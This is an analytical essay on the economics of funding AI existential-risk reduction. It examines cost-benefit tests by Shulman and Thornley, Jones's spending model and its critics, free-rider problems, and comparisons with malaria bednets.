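The value of a statistical life (VSL) is harder to apply to large risks, because it only shows how people trade money for safety when the change in risk is small. At $7 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans come to $2.3 quadrillion, far more than the country could ever pay. Parson cites work by Ronald Howard in which the value per unit of risk stays roughly constant up to a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

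The cautious case stays within that limit. The spending lowers each American's risk by 0.055 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,800, and costs about $1,200 a head over ten years. The estimated benefit to all Americans is about $1,960 a head, a sum many people could pay. For one citizen, this is a fairly ordinary safety purchase, even though everyone else is buying the same protection.

In the less cautious case, each person's risk falls by 0.28 percentage points, or 1 in 360, which is outside the limit. The benefit of $8.05 trillion comes to about $24,400 for every American, or nearly $100,000 for a family of four, which is more than many families could pay. The ratio of 20 is therefore a poor guide to how much the government should be willing to spend. It still supports the $400 billion package, because someone who would pay $1,960 for a small cut in risk would pay at least as much for a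 larger one.

None of this shows that people place the same value on avoiding death in a catastrophe that kills many others as on avoiding death on their own. Barrett (2017) leaves the value of a statistical life out of an analysis of global catastrophes because it "may be inappropriate given the scale", and compares measures by how much risk they remove per dollar. This method works for choosing between two safety programmes, but it can't show whether either is worth its cost.

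The value of a statistical life (VSL) could be higher or lower for catastrophe risk than for ordinary risks. A catastrophe would also kill a person's children and friends, and a VSL based on her own risk leaves out what she would pay to protect them. Shulman and Thornley point out that British and American agencies have recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents because cancer is a worse way to die, and they think the same reasoning applies to a nuclear winter or an engineered plague. But some people buy safety mainly so that their family won't be left without them, and that motive is weaker if the family would die too. We can't tell from studies of wages and smoke alarms which effect is stronger, though the wish to protect their children seems likely to matter more to most parents.

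In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, grants that economists' tools suit marginal changes and risks that markets can price. He would still use cost-benefit analysis because he sees no other disciplined way to weigh a loss as large as extinction.

An analyst should compare whole sets of measures rather than test one danger at a time. According to a research summary by the American Economic Association, once society has removed one possible disaster, it is somewhat less willing to pay to remove the next. Asteroid defence, for example, is worth less if climate change stops being a threat, even if the risk from asteroids is unchanged. The effect is probably slight for a package that lowers total risk by a tenth of a percentage point, but it would matter for programmes large enough to remove most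 of a danger.

### Deaths outside the United States

The test counts only Americans, who are a small minority of the people the package would protect. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people saves at least five million lives on average. The 181,500 American lives counted in the test are less than 4% of that total.

Leaving out people in other countries is hard to defend on moral grounds, and the argument from near-term risk doesn't require it, since that argument applies to people alive today wherever they live. There is also a precedent for counting foreigners, because the Biden administration included harm abroad in its social cost of carbon, the official estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide emissions. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, the 2023 circular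 explained when agencies could consider global effects, but it is no longer in force. ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric to Side* describes how successive administrations and courts have reversed one another on the carbon estimate.

A result that counts only Americans holds under all these reversals, which is a good reason to present it that way. But each country that counts only its own citizens will spend too little. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious inputs, it is worth $646 billion to the United States, which should refuse to pay for it alone. A coalition should pay for it if the rest of the world values each life saved at about $145,000 or more on average, a small fraction of any American VSL.

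Smaller countries have even less reason to act alone. Australia has about 27 million people, so at the same VSL and discount rate, the 0.1-point cut is worth about $53 billion to its citizens. The $400 billion package would fail the test by a wide margin. A $10 billion AI programme would have to cut the risk by about 0.019 points, twelve times the cut the United States would need. As Leigh observes in the lecture, every country benefits when one of them pays, so each government has reason to hope another will.

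### Whether longtermism asks for too much

Shulman and Thornley want cost-benefit analysis to replace the longtermist argument in government, partly because they think that argument demands too much. If the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then even a tiny cut in existential risk justifies almost any sacrifice by the present generation. Voters would remove the government they imagine acting on this, which cuts Social Security and medical care, pays researchers to stay out of risky fields, and builds sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation.

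RealClearScience describes a calculation in which every present and future life is worth only $50,000. Even at that value, it would be sensible to spend up to $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the size of the world economy, on preventing a catastrophic asteroid strike.

Ord disagreed with the paper in a public exchange with its authors. He argued that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad, and that some of them are based on the past. For example, a person may think it terrible for her generation to break a chain of ten thousand others. He saw no reason why all such views should require extreme sacrifices. Even someone who gives equal weight to people at every date can accept limits on what a government may force its citizens to give up, just as someone who gives equal weight to people in every country can. Ord also doubted that longtermists had made any serious proposal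 that went too far. He had himself suggested raising the world's spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of a percent of its income, and perhaps to 1% in the longer term. He thought this was close to the paper's own package, which amounts to 2% of a year's American output.

They replied that they were targeting only the best-known longtermist argument, which rests on the enormous number of people who could live in the future, and agreed that other versions don't overshoot. They also corrected the comparison by noting that the $400 billion is spread over ten years, which makes it about 0.2% of output a year. They still objected that a government can't use the milder arguments to decide where to stop. An official with a list of proposals has to know how much each billion dollars must reduce the risk, and can't work that out from respect for the chain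 of generations.

Ord seems right that longtermists need not be fanatics, and most of his examples go unanswered. But the paper's point about budgets holds. Under its cautious inputs, each $1 billion must cut the risk by at least 0.00019 percentage points, or about 1 in 520,000, to pass the test for living Americans. Officials can apply this threshold even if they think it is too strict or too lenient.

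Stopping at the threshold would leave future generations only slightly less protected if Shulman and Thornley are right that further spending soon achieves much less. In one of their examples, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only 0.25 more. They conclude that a government that funded everything up to the threshold would cut existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. It is much less certain that AI follows the same pattern, because safety methods can also depend on one another. For example, a test that detects deception is of little use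 without a law that makes companies act on the results.

Living citizens may also be willing to pay to help future generations, and a cost-benefit test can include that. The US Department of Justice once counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year to benefit the distant future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, which would save few people alive today but might allow humanity to recover from a catastrophe.

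## Working out what a self-interested society would spend

Shulman and Thornley weighed the benefits of one package of measures against its cost. Jones asks how much a society should spend if its members care only about their own survival. In his main case, it should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, far more than any government has considered.

That figure is much too high. It solves Jones's equation, but the equation weighs ten years of safety research against only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption are counted, his main case supports no spending. A very large budget would still be justified if the risk were higher, or the research more effective, than he assumes.

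### One person facing one danger

Jones uses the two-period model of survival described earlier, with one average person representing society. That person spends a share x of their income on safety each year until the danger arrives, which is ten years from now in the main case. The model doesn't discount for growth, because the spending buys survival.

Her best choice again satisfies u′(c₀) = −p′(x)βV₁. Set her income at 1, so that she consumes 1 − x. Jones rearranges the condition into

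x/(1 − x) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is whatever remains after the spending, and the value of life is the worth of her remaining years measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so Jones puts this last number at 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, both of which he considers low, the result is

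0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

or roughly 1.8% of GDP.

Effectiveness depends on how much society already spends, so the full model needs a formula for the risk. In the notation used so far, it is

p(x) = (1 − φ)p₀ + φp₀e^(−kx)

Without any safety spending, the risk is p₀. Spending can remove only a fraction φ of that risk, and k determines how quickly the removable part shrinks. In the main case, p₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and a sum equal to one year's GDP halves whatever removable risk is left. The first such sum cuts the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, and the second cuts it to 0.625%, so returns diminish. Because she pays for ten years, k is 10 × ln 2, or 6.93.

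| Input | Main case | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without safety spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Part of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 5–20 |
| η, which sets how fast extra consumption loses value | 2 | Fixed |
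| Pure time preference | About 1% a year | Fixed |
| Weight on future generations | None | Fixed |

Jones lowers the 180 before he uses it. A 40-year-old with 40 years left today will have 30 left when the danger arrives, which brings her life down to $7.5 million, or 135 years of consumption. Ten years of pure time preference reduce that to about 122. Her best choice then satisfies his equation (6):

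e^(kx) = k × φ × p₀ × 122 × (1 − x)²

The last factor is squared because η is 2, and it accounts for each further dollar hurting more as she gives up more of her income. The two sides are about equal at x = 0.158, where the left is e^(6.93 × 0.158) = 2.99 and the right is 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × 0.842² = 3.00. Spending this much would remove two thirds of the removable risk and leave a total risk of 0.67%.

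### How the answer moves

Jones changes one input at a time:

| Change from the main case | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
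| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% |

The best budget is smaller than in the main case if research works either better or worse than assumed there. Weak research isn't worth much money, while very strong research soon removes the risk that can be removed. If the danger is five years away rather than twenty, the best budget is a larger share of GDP each year but a smaller total, about 0.85 years' GDP compared with two.

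For the last row, Jones adds a future population as large as the present one and values each future life at twice an average remaining life today. He describes this as tripling the value of life, but tripling it gives only 27.4%. The calculation gives the row's 29.5% if the reduction from 40 years left to 30 applies only to people alive today.

The same equation shows when society should spend nothing. At x = 0 the left side is 1, so the first dollar is worth spending only if

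k × φ × p₀ × 122 > 1

In the main case the product is 4.2 (Jones's approximation gives 3). The product drops below 1 if the risk is under about 0.24%, or if spending can remove less than about 12% of the risk.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the first table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and between the two in fewer than 2%. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

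These results have stayed the same across versions. The main case was already 15.8% in Jones's draft of January 2025. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the chapter in the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, though it changes the period in which the danger could arrive from a decade to a "decade or two". In an interview for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) again reports an average slightly above 8% and zero spending in about a third of the runs.

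### Ten years of payments

Jones's own figures show that 15.8% of GDP a year can't be right. He calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP to the average person, or 6% a year for ten years. Yet in the main case she pays 15.8% a year for ten years, nearly 1.6 years' GDP in total, to remove two thirds of that risk.

The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones counts ten years' income as 1 when he works out what money buys, so a year's GDP is 0.1, but he counts one year's consumption as 1 when he values a life at 180. The correction has no published source, but it is easy to check in dollars. In the main case, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person.

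Counting all ten years of lost consumption makes the right side of the equation a tenth as large. With no spending, the right side is then 0.42, so the first dollar returns 42 cents and a self-interested person should keep it. Spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 2.4%. Jones's best budgets for a ten-year horizon now apply to risks ten times as high as the ones he gives, so the best budget is 15.8% at a risk of 10% and 8.3% at a risk of 5%. His quick estimate of 1.8% becomes 0.18% a year, or about $55 billion.

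A smaller mismatch is that Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but the budget as a share of GDP, which is 1.5 times as large as consumption. Using GDP for both would raise the 2.4% threshold to about 3.6%.

Averaging the best budgets from the 10 million simulation runs also doesn't give the best budget overall, because a society has to choose one without knowing which run describes its situation. Whether the first dollar is worth spending depends on its average return across all the runs. After the correction, that return is about 52 cents with Jones's main ranges and about $2.60 if the risk could be anything up to 10%.

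How much of his conclusion holds depends mostly on how effectively spending reduces the risk. At a risk of 1%, the corrected best budget would be 2.0% of GDP a year if a tenth of a year's GDP could halve the removable risk, and 0.5% if a hundredth could. At that level of risk, the budget would never be more than about 2.1%, however effective the spending.

Jones has also defended a smaller sum, a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Jones's slides of August 2025 call this "straightforward to justify", and Jones (2026) repeats the figure in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Ten years of that spending, a trillion dollars in total, would cost each American about $2,900. At Jones's value of life after discounting, it breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.043 percentage points, about one twenty-third of a 1% risk. In the main case it falls short, because it would lower the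 risk by only about a quarter of that amount. But it is reasonable to think that a trillion dollars of research could remove a twentieth of the risk, and anyone who thinks so should agree with Jones about the $100 billion.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also compares AI risk with Covid-19, without using a model. Covid-19 killed about 0.3% of people, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by cutting back on economic activity. If the risk from AI is at least as large, he argues, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

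Society gave up 4% of GDP for roughly one year during the pandemic. In proportion, a 1% risk would justify spending about 13% of a year's GDP, or 1.3% a year over a decade. Jones points out that the pandemic was short and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. In 2020, he and two co-authors calculated that avoiding a death rate of 0.44% would have been worth 28% of GDP.

A more serious difficulty is that the 0.3% died despite the sacrifice. Americans' sacrifice should be measured against the deaths it prevented, and their number is uncertain. If the precautions saved as many people as the disease killed, each life saved cost about $1.1 million in lost output, a ninth of the official value. If they saved fewer, each cost more. Some of the output was lost because sick people couldn't work, which made no one safer.

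In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) adds that much of the protection against Covid-19 went to the people and countries that took the measures. People who stayed at home lowered their own risk more than anyone else's, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. No country could keep protection against extinction for itself.

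She therefore prefers asteroids as a comparison. By her estimate, the United States has spent up to $3 billion on planetary defence and lowered the chance that an asteroid wipes out its population within ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, that implies the country valued an American life at about $750,000, a tenth of what Jones assumes. Her estimate includes smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, and treats a strike on American soil as fatal to the whole country. Counting only asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation raises the value to about $1.2 million, still far below the official figure.

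A low budget doesn't prove that the amount is right. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% opposed it. She suggests that voters may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or may be unable to judge whether spending on a remote danger is enough. The second explanation fits AI at least as well, because nobody can measure its risk the way astronomers can track an asteroid.

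Danial Lashkari doubts the parallel for another reason in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, slides he presented as an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Covid-19 deaths were plain to see and the cost of preventing them was well defined, while both are speculative for AI. He proposes climate change as an alternative comparison and puts current American spending on prevention at 0.6–1.2%, apparently of GDP. Rich countries do, then, sometimes spend about 1% on a long-term danger, though governments have had decades to find climate measures to fund.

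### Whether anyone could spend the money well

Gilson puts one per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article, notes that Jones doesn't suggest how to spend so much. It guesses that the money could go on salaries for leading computer scientists, on lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties, and on a great deal of computing power. It attributes the estimate that the world spent just over $100 million in 2024 to Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who searched databases of grants. Even Jones's $100 billion would be about a thousand times as much.

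Jones's formula for the risk is unreliable for an increase on that scale. It implies that the first $10 billion would remove almost exactly as much risk as the next $10 billion, because both are tiny compared with a year's GDP. In a field with a few excellent projects and many mediocre ones, the first billions would reduce risk far more than the main case implies, and later billions far less. That favours a budget well above today's but well below his percentages.

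As the economist Li Gan (2026) also notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, no existing measurement settles the question. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a leading AI company that shifts computing power from its customers to safety researchers. When the risk of catastrophe starts at 25%, the shift lowers it to 14%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. In Jones's main case, removing even a quarter of the risk requires spending a whole year's GDP. The huge gap between these results shows only how little is known, since Gan took the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements and Jones chose a round number.

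Gan's model also accounts for competition over scarce chips, which a budget in dollars can hide. Safety researchers need the same chips as the people building more capable systems, and outsiders find it hard to tell the two kinds of work apart. Lashkari similarly objects that Jones separates safety spending from AI development, when most of the measures that experts propose would also affect how fast AI advances. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further, writing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI down dramatically. If he is right, a research budget can remove almost none of the risk, and society would have to accept slower AI progress to be safer.

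Lashkari doubts that the survey of AI researchers estimates the risk soundly, partly because people handle small probabilities badly, and he quotes critics who think the organisers' concern about extinction shaped the questions. These are reasons to distrust the survey's 5% median, but Jones's main case uses 1%. Lashkari also infers from research on how the VSL rises with income that η is only 0.3–0.8. At 0.5, Jones's uncorrected answer would rise to about 19%, so his choice of η = 2 doesn't inflate it.

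Lashkari's point about uncertainty is harder to answer. Jones averages over what he doesn't know, but many people dislike gambling on unknown odds and would choose whatever does best in the worst plausible case. If they are unsure only about the size of the risk, they should plan for the highest plausible risk and spend more. If they are also unsure whether safety research works, the worst case is that it achieves nothing, so they should spend nothing. Lashkari adds that a society will learn more about the danger as AI develops. This supports budgets that can change quickly, and early spending on finding out which research works.

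### Why a citizen might vote for the tax and give nothing

Jones treats society as one person, and so assumes that whoever pays for safety gets all the benefit. A government can come close to this by taxing everyone, but a private donor pays for safety that mostly benefits other people.

By Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a tax of $1,212 per American would pay for their $400 billion package and buy each American protection worth about $1,957. Without the benefit to people not yet born, that protection is worth about $1,570, which is still more than the tax.

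Without a tax, a woman who gave $1,000 would buy protection worth $1,615 to Americans as a group, if her money did as much good as the average dollar in the package. Her own share would be one part in 330 million, or about half a thousandth of a cent (a full thousandth without the 7% discount rate). Being rich enough to give more wouldn't help, because her benefit would only grow in proportion to her gift. Giving would make sense for her own safety alone only if she valued her life at more than $700 trillion.

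The tax is a good bargain for her only because everyone else pays $1,212 too. If the others pay, she does even better by not paying, since the package would lose almost nothing without her share. Because of this free-rider problem, self-interest supports compulsory common funding but not private donations. A donor needs some concern for other people, and then she has to ask whether a different gift would help them more.

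Companies are in a similar position. In Gilson's interview, Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that holding back would hardly change the outcome. A company that lowers the risk bears the whole cost and gets a tiny part of the benefit. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI runs on and spending the revenue on safety research, so that the firms creating the danger would fund it.

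No authority exists to levy the tax across countries. Chevalier warns that some countries might not only let others pay but also add to the risk. If the United States restrained its own AI companies, countries with more to gain from quick growth could speed up theirs and undo part of the reduction in risk.

### What people of different ages gain

Jones takes the average American to be 40. He values a life at $250,000 for each year left in it, so by this measure young people gain much more from safety than old people do.

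The simple population in which everyone lives to 80 shows how much more. Suppose the catastrophe would come in ten years, and spread Shulman and Thornley's $7 million VSL over the 40 years that the average victim would have left, which makes a year of life worth $175,000. Their package then gives each person protection worth about $49 for every year that she stands to lose:

| Age now | Years left in ten years' time | Value of the protection |
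|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | $2,970 |
| 20 | 50 | $2,470 |
| 40 | 30 | $1,480 |
| 50 | 20 | $990 |
| 60 | 10 | $490 |
| 70 or over | 0 | $0 |

Many people now over 70 will be alive in ten years, so the figures in the last rows are too low, but the pattern is right. An equal tax of $1,212 per person would be worth it to people under about 45 and a loss for everyone older.

Children don't pay taxes, so adults would have to cover the whole cost, at about $1,560 each. On the cautious figures, the average adult would gain only about $1,080, so purely selfish adults would reject the package. If every death counted the same, as in official practice, the average adult would gain about $1,640, and they would narrowly accept it.

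Parents have a much stronger reason to pay. A 40-year-old with one 10-year-old child gains about $4,450 if she values the child's survival at the amount the table gives for the child. With Shulman and Thornley's less cautious inputs, each year of life at stake is worth about twelve times as much, and everyone under about 67 gains even without counting children.

The date of the catastrophe matters more to older people. If it is twenty years away, someone in this population who is 60 today would lose no years of life, while a 20-year-old would lose 40.

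## Comparing safety spending with other help for living people

A private donor who funds AI safety for the sake of other living people could instead buy mosquito nets or vaccines, or give cash to the poor. Safety spending can pass a cost-benefit test and still do living people less good than these alternatives.

### Lewis's estimate

Gregory Lewis, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), estimated the cost of saving a year of life for people already alive by making human extinction less likely. He considered extinction from any cause, not only AI. His calculation runs:

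1. The world has 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so each has about 32.5 years left.
2. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose 7.6 billion × 32.5 = 247 billion life-years.
3. The risk of extinction is 1% over the century, spread evenly, or 0.01% a year.
4. Spending $1 billion in a year removes a hundredth of that year's risk, which is one chance in a million. Lewis borrowed this figure from the biosecurity model by Millett and Snyder-Beattie.

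One millionth of 247 billion life-years is 247,000, at about $4,000 each. Lewis entered ranges instead of single numbers, and his average saving was around 330,000 life-years. He reported a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year and a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

Those results look inconsistent, since $1 billion divided by 330,000 is only about $3,000. The likely reason is that the $9,200 is an average of costs per life-year, which is raised sharply by cases where the money achieves little. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save 100,000 or 500,000 life-years. The cost per life-year is then either $10,000 or $2,000, which averages $6,000, but a donor who made many such gifts would pay $3,333 per life-year. The $3,000 figure is therefore the better guide for a donor who wants to save as many life-years as possible.

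Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is good value by the standards of rich countries' health spending but poor value compared with the best global health charities. He added that we should be suspicious if it turned out to be the best buy on a person-affecting view. A commenter in the forum discussion of *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* put the cost of saving a life with bednets at $3,000 to $7,000 or more, roughly $50 to $120 for each year that a rescued child might live. Lewis's conclusion also holds at a bednet cost of $3,000 per life saved.

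### The correction for people who age and die

Lewis counted the life-years people would lose if they died now. That is right for money spent against this year's risk, but, as Lewis pointed out, a programme that runs all century does less for present people every year, as some of them die and the rest grow old. A commenter in the same discussion calculated that spending the money ten years later would raise the cost per life-year from about $9,000 to $12,000. The simple population in which everyone lives to 80 gives the same answer, because in ten years people alive today would have 77% as many life-years left as they have now, and $9,200 ÷ 0.77 is about $12,000.

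Over a whole century, the average share is

(1/100) × (80/3) ≈ 27%

because the share falls from 100% to zero over 80 years and stays there. The cost per life-year is then nearly four times as high, at about $11,000 instead of $3,000, or $34,500 instead of $9,200.

### A risk concentrated in the next ten years

Short timelines reverse most of this. Keep Lewis's population, but put the whole 1% risk into the next ten years, at 0.1% a year. The programme still costs $1 billion a year and removes a hundredth of the risk. People alive today hold on average 88% of the life-years over the decade, or 217 billion, so the cost per life-year is

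$10 billion ÷ (1% × 1% × 217 billion) ≈ $460

That is almost nine times cheaper than the $4,000 from Lewis's single numbers, because each year of spending is now applied to ten times as much risk. It also assumes that removing a hundredth of a large risk costs no more than removing a hundredth of a small one, which may be wrong.

| Change | Cost per life-year | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | $460 | $14,000 |
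| Risk of 10% | $46 | $1,400 |
| Risk of 0.1% | $4,600 | $140,000 |
| $10 billion removes 10% of the risk | $46 | $1,400 |
| $10 billion removes 0.1% of the risk | $4,600 | $140,000 |
| The catastrophe kills only 5/9 of people | $830 | $25,000 |
| The catastrophe comes at the end of the ten years | $530 | $15,000 |

The exact date within the decade has little effect on the result, but the size of the risk and the share of it that spending removes can each change the result by a factor of a hundred. If the estimates of both are wrong in the same direction, the cost could be anywhere from $5 to $46,000 per life-year.

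### Why a later estimate was 350 times cheaper

In 2022, Eli Lifland made a rough comparison that counted current lives only. He put the cost of saving a life through work on AI risk at about $375, against $4,500 for bednets. His starting point was an estimate by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. He assumed that the spending would last 30 years and took Ord's 10% as the risk:

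$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 10% × 1%) = $375

Lewis's point estimates give $1 billion ÷ (7.6 billion × 0.0001%), or about $132,000 per life, 350 times Lifland's figure. Two inputs explain nearly all of the gap. Lifland's risk is ten times as large, and he assumes $3 billion would remove a hundredth of it, while Lewis's programme costs $100 billion over the century, 33 times as much. Lifland wasn't sure whether the 1% in his source meant a relative cut or a cut of one percentage point, and the 30 years were his own guess.

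His estimate also needs the correction for ageing. If the 10% risk is spread evenly over the century, only 40% of the victims would be people alive today, and the cost rises to about $940 per life. Counting life-years narrows the gap with bednets further, because bednets mostly save small children. If a rescued child lives another 60 years, AI safety costs about $43 per life-year and bednets about $75. These two adjustments reduce AI safety's advantage from twelve to one to less than two to one, and it would disappear if returns to safety spending have diminished even modestly since the first projects.

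Other guesses are lower still. One commenter on Lewis's post suggested $125 per life, assuming a 10% risk within 50 years and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. Another had helped build a model in which 10,000 researchers working for ten years cut the risk by one percentage point, at a cost of about £2 per QALY. He later thought that figure should be 10 to 100 times higher.

### Current prices and thresholds

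GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, approved its largest grant, of $276 million, in May 2026. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the grant will buy 92 million malaria nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and should prevent about 67,000 deaths. That comes to $4,100 per death prevented, or about $69 per life-year if each child saved lives another 60 years. The average costs in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) are similar, from $3,500 per life saved for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for nets.

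Health services in rich countries pay far more. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which medicines the public health service should fund. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025) reports that the old threshold of £20,000–30,000 per QALY had not formally risen since 1999. NICE now uses £25,000–35,000, and for ultra-rare diseases it can accept £100,000–300,000.

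The Center for Pharmacoeconomics' *What NICE's higher cost-effectiveness threshold means* converts the standard range to $33,000–47,000 and notes that American analyses often use $100,000–150,000. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American body that assesses drug prices, also sets the top of its benchmark range at $150,000 per year of life gained, with every year weighted equally (ICER 2025).

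Lewis's $9,200 is well below all of these thresholds, but his century-long programme, at $34,500 after the correction, would be borderline for NICE. These comparisons count each life-year as a full QALY. Allowing for ill health would raise the cost per QALY somewhat, though Lewis doubted that it would double.

The next table shows how much risk a $10 billion programme must remove to meet each standard, assuming the danger falls within the next ten years and a year of life counts equally everywhere.

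| Standard | Cost per life-year | Cut needed (points) | Share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| American threshold, upper end | $150,000 | 0.00003 | 0.003% |
| NICE threshold, lower end | $33,000 | 0.00014 | 0.014% |
| A project at GiveWell's funding bar | $183 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| The Congo nets | $69 | 0.067 | 6.7% |

The government test for living Americans required a cut in risk of only 0.0019 points, so matching the nets is a standard about 35 times as strict. If every death counts the same regardless of age, matching the nets requires a cut of 0.034 points, which is still 18 times the American figure. The health-service thresholds are far less strict because they reflect willingness to pay, not the cost of saving a life where that is cheap.

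A donor who adds money today may not prevent deaths as cheaply as the Congo nets grant. GiveWell rates that grant at 16 times its benchmark for comparing programmes, but its minimum for funding is 6 times. A project at that minimum that did the same kind of good would cost about $11,000 per death prevented. This is the fairer comparison for a large sum, since global health spending has diminishing returns too.

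The estimates for nets are also much more certain than those for AI safety. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* compares child deaths in nearby households on opposite sides of provincial borders, only one of which had recently received nets, and finds that net campaigns significantly reduced child deaths. GiveWell still worries that other funders may withdraw, and the middle half of its projections runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times its benchmark, a roughly fourfold range. For AI safety, estimates of a single input can reasonably differ by a factor of a hundred.

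### Children, adults and those not yet born

People killed by a catastrophe in the next decade would lose about 30 years of life on average, half of what a child saved from malaria might gain. Comparing costs per life instead of per life-year therefore makes AI safety look twice as cost-effective relative to malaria prevention.

Some philosophers think that a death at 20 is worse than a death at 2, because a toddler has hardly any psychological connection to the adult she would become. According to a commenter in the discussion of Lewis's post, most people with person-affecting views accept some version of this. This view weakens the case for nets. But adults also change over time, so the same reasoning gives less weight to the distant years that a 30-year-old would lose in a catastrophe. The commenter guessed that the discount would be about 2% a year.

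Another commenter said they had met a surprising number of people who think death is bad only for those left behind. On that view, a painless extinction would harm nobody, while bed nets would still spare parents the grief of losing a child.

Strict presentism also makes bednets look less cost-effective. The Congo campaigns run from 2027 to 2029, so roughly half of the children under five whom the nets protect will have been born after GiveWell approved the grant. A strict presentist would have to ignore those children, and the cost per death prevented among present people could then be close to $8,000. Few people would consider this a good reason to think less of bednets.

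### The claim of today's poor

Schelling's objection that the living poor have a stronger claim on the money still applies if timelines are short. Safety spending would then benefit people alive today, but most of them are better off than a family in rural Congo that could have received the money instead. Safety spending helps the poor more than letting rich taxpayers keep the money would, but most of its benefit goes to people richer than those who would receive bed nets.

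The poorest people would also benefit from preventing an AI catastrophe, since it would kill them too, but their share of the benefit would be small. Under the assumptions that gave $14,000 per life, $276 million of safety spending would save about 20,000 lives on average, about 2,000 of them among the poorest tenth of the world. The same money spent on nets prevents 67,000 deaths, nearly all of them among very poor people. For safety spending to save as many lives among the poorest tenth as nets do, $10 billion would have to remove about a third of a 1% risk, or 3.4% of a 10% risk.

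The gap is just as clear for one child. GiveWell estimates that, without nets, 0.88% of young children in the areas covered die of malaria each year, and that a year of effective net protection cuts this risk by 24–56%, or 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on the place. The $10 billion safety programme would lower the same child's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points over the whole decade. Even completely removing a 1% AI risk would improve her chance of survival by no more than two to five years of effective net protection would.

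The reply works better against other ways of helping the poor. A post by Nardo on the Effective Altruism Forum compares bed nets with cash for ten poor people. In its illustrative model, cash does about 2.5 times as much good as nets if superintelligent AI never arrives. If there is a 50% chance that it arrives and makes everyone rich, nets do about twice as much good as cash, because growth discounting lowers the value of the cash but not of survival.

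How much the poor lose also depends on where the money comes from. If a rich country takes it from medicines that cost £30,000 per QALY, the poorest abroad lose almost nothing and gain some protection. But a foundation that could pay for either safety or nets faces a conflict between the two. Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI safety, supplied $212 million of the Congo grant. Its budget for the poor is not fixed, however. In 2026 it raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, in what it called a "one-off surge".

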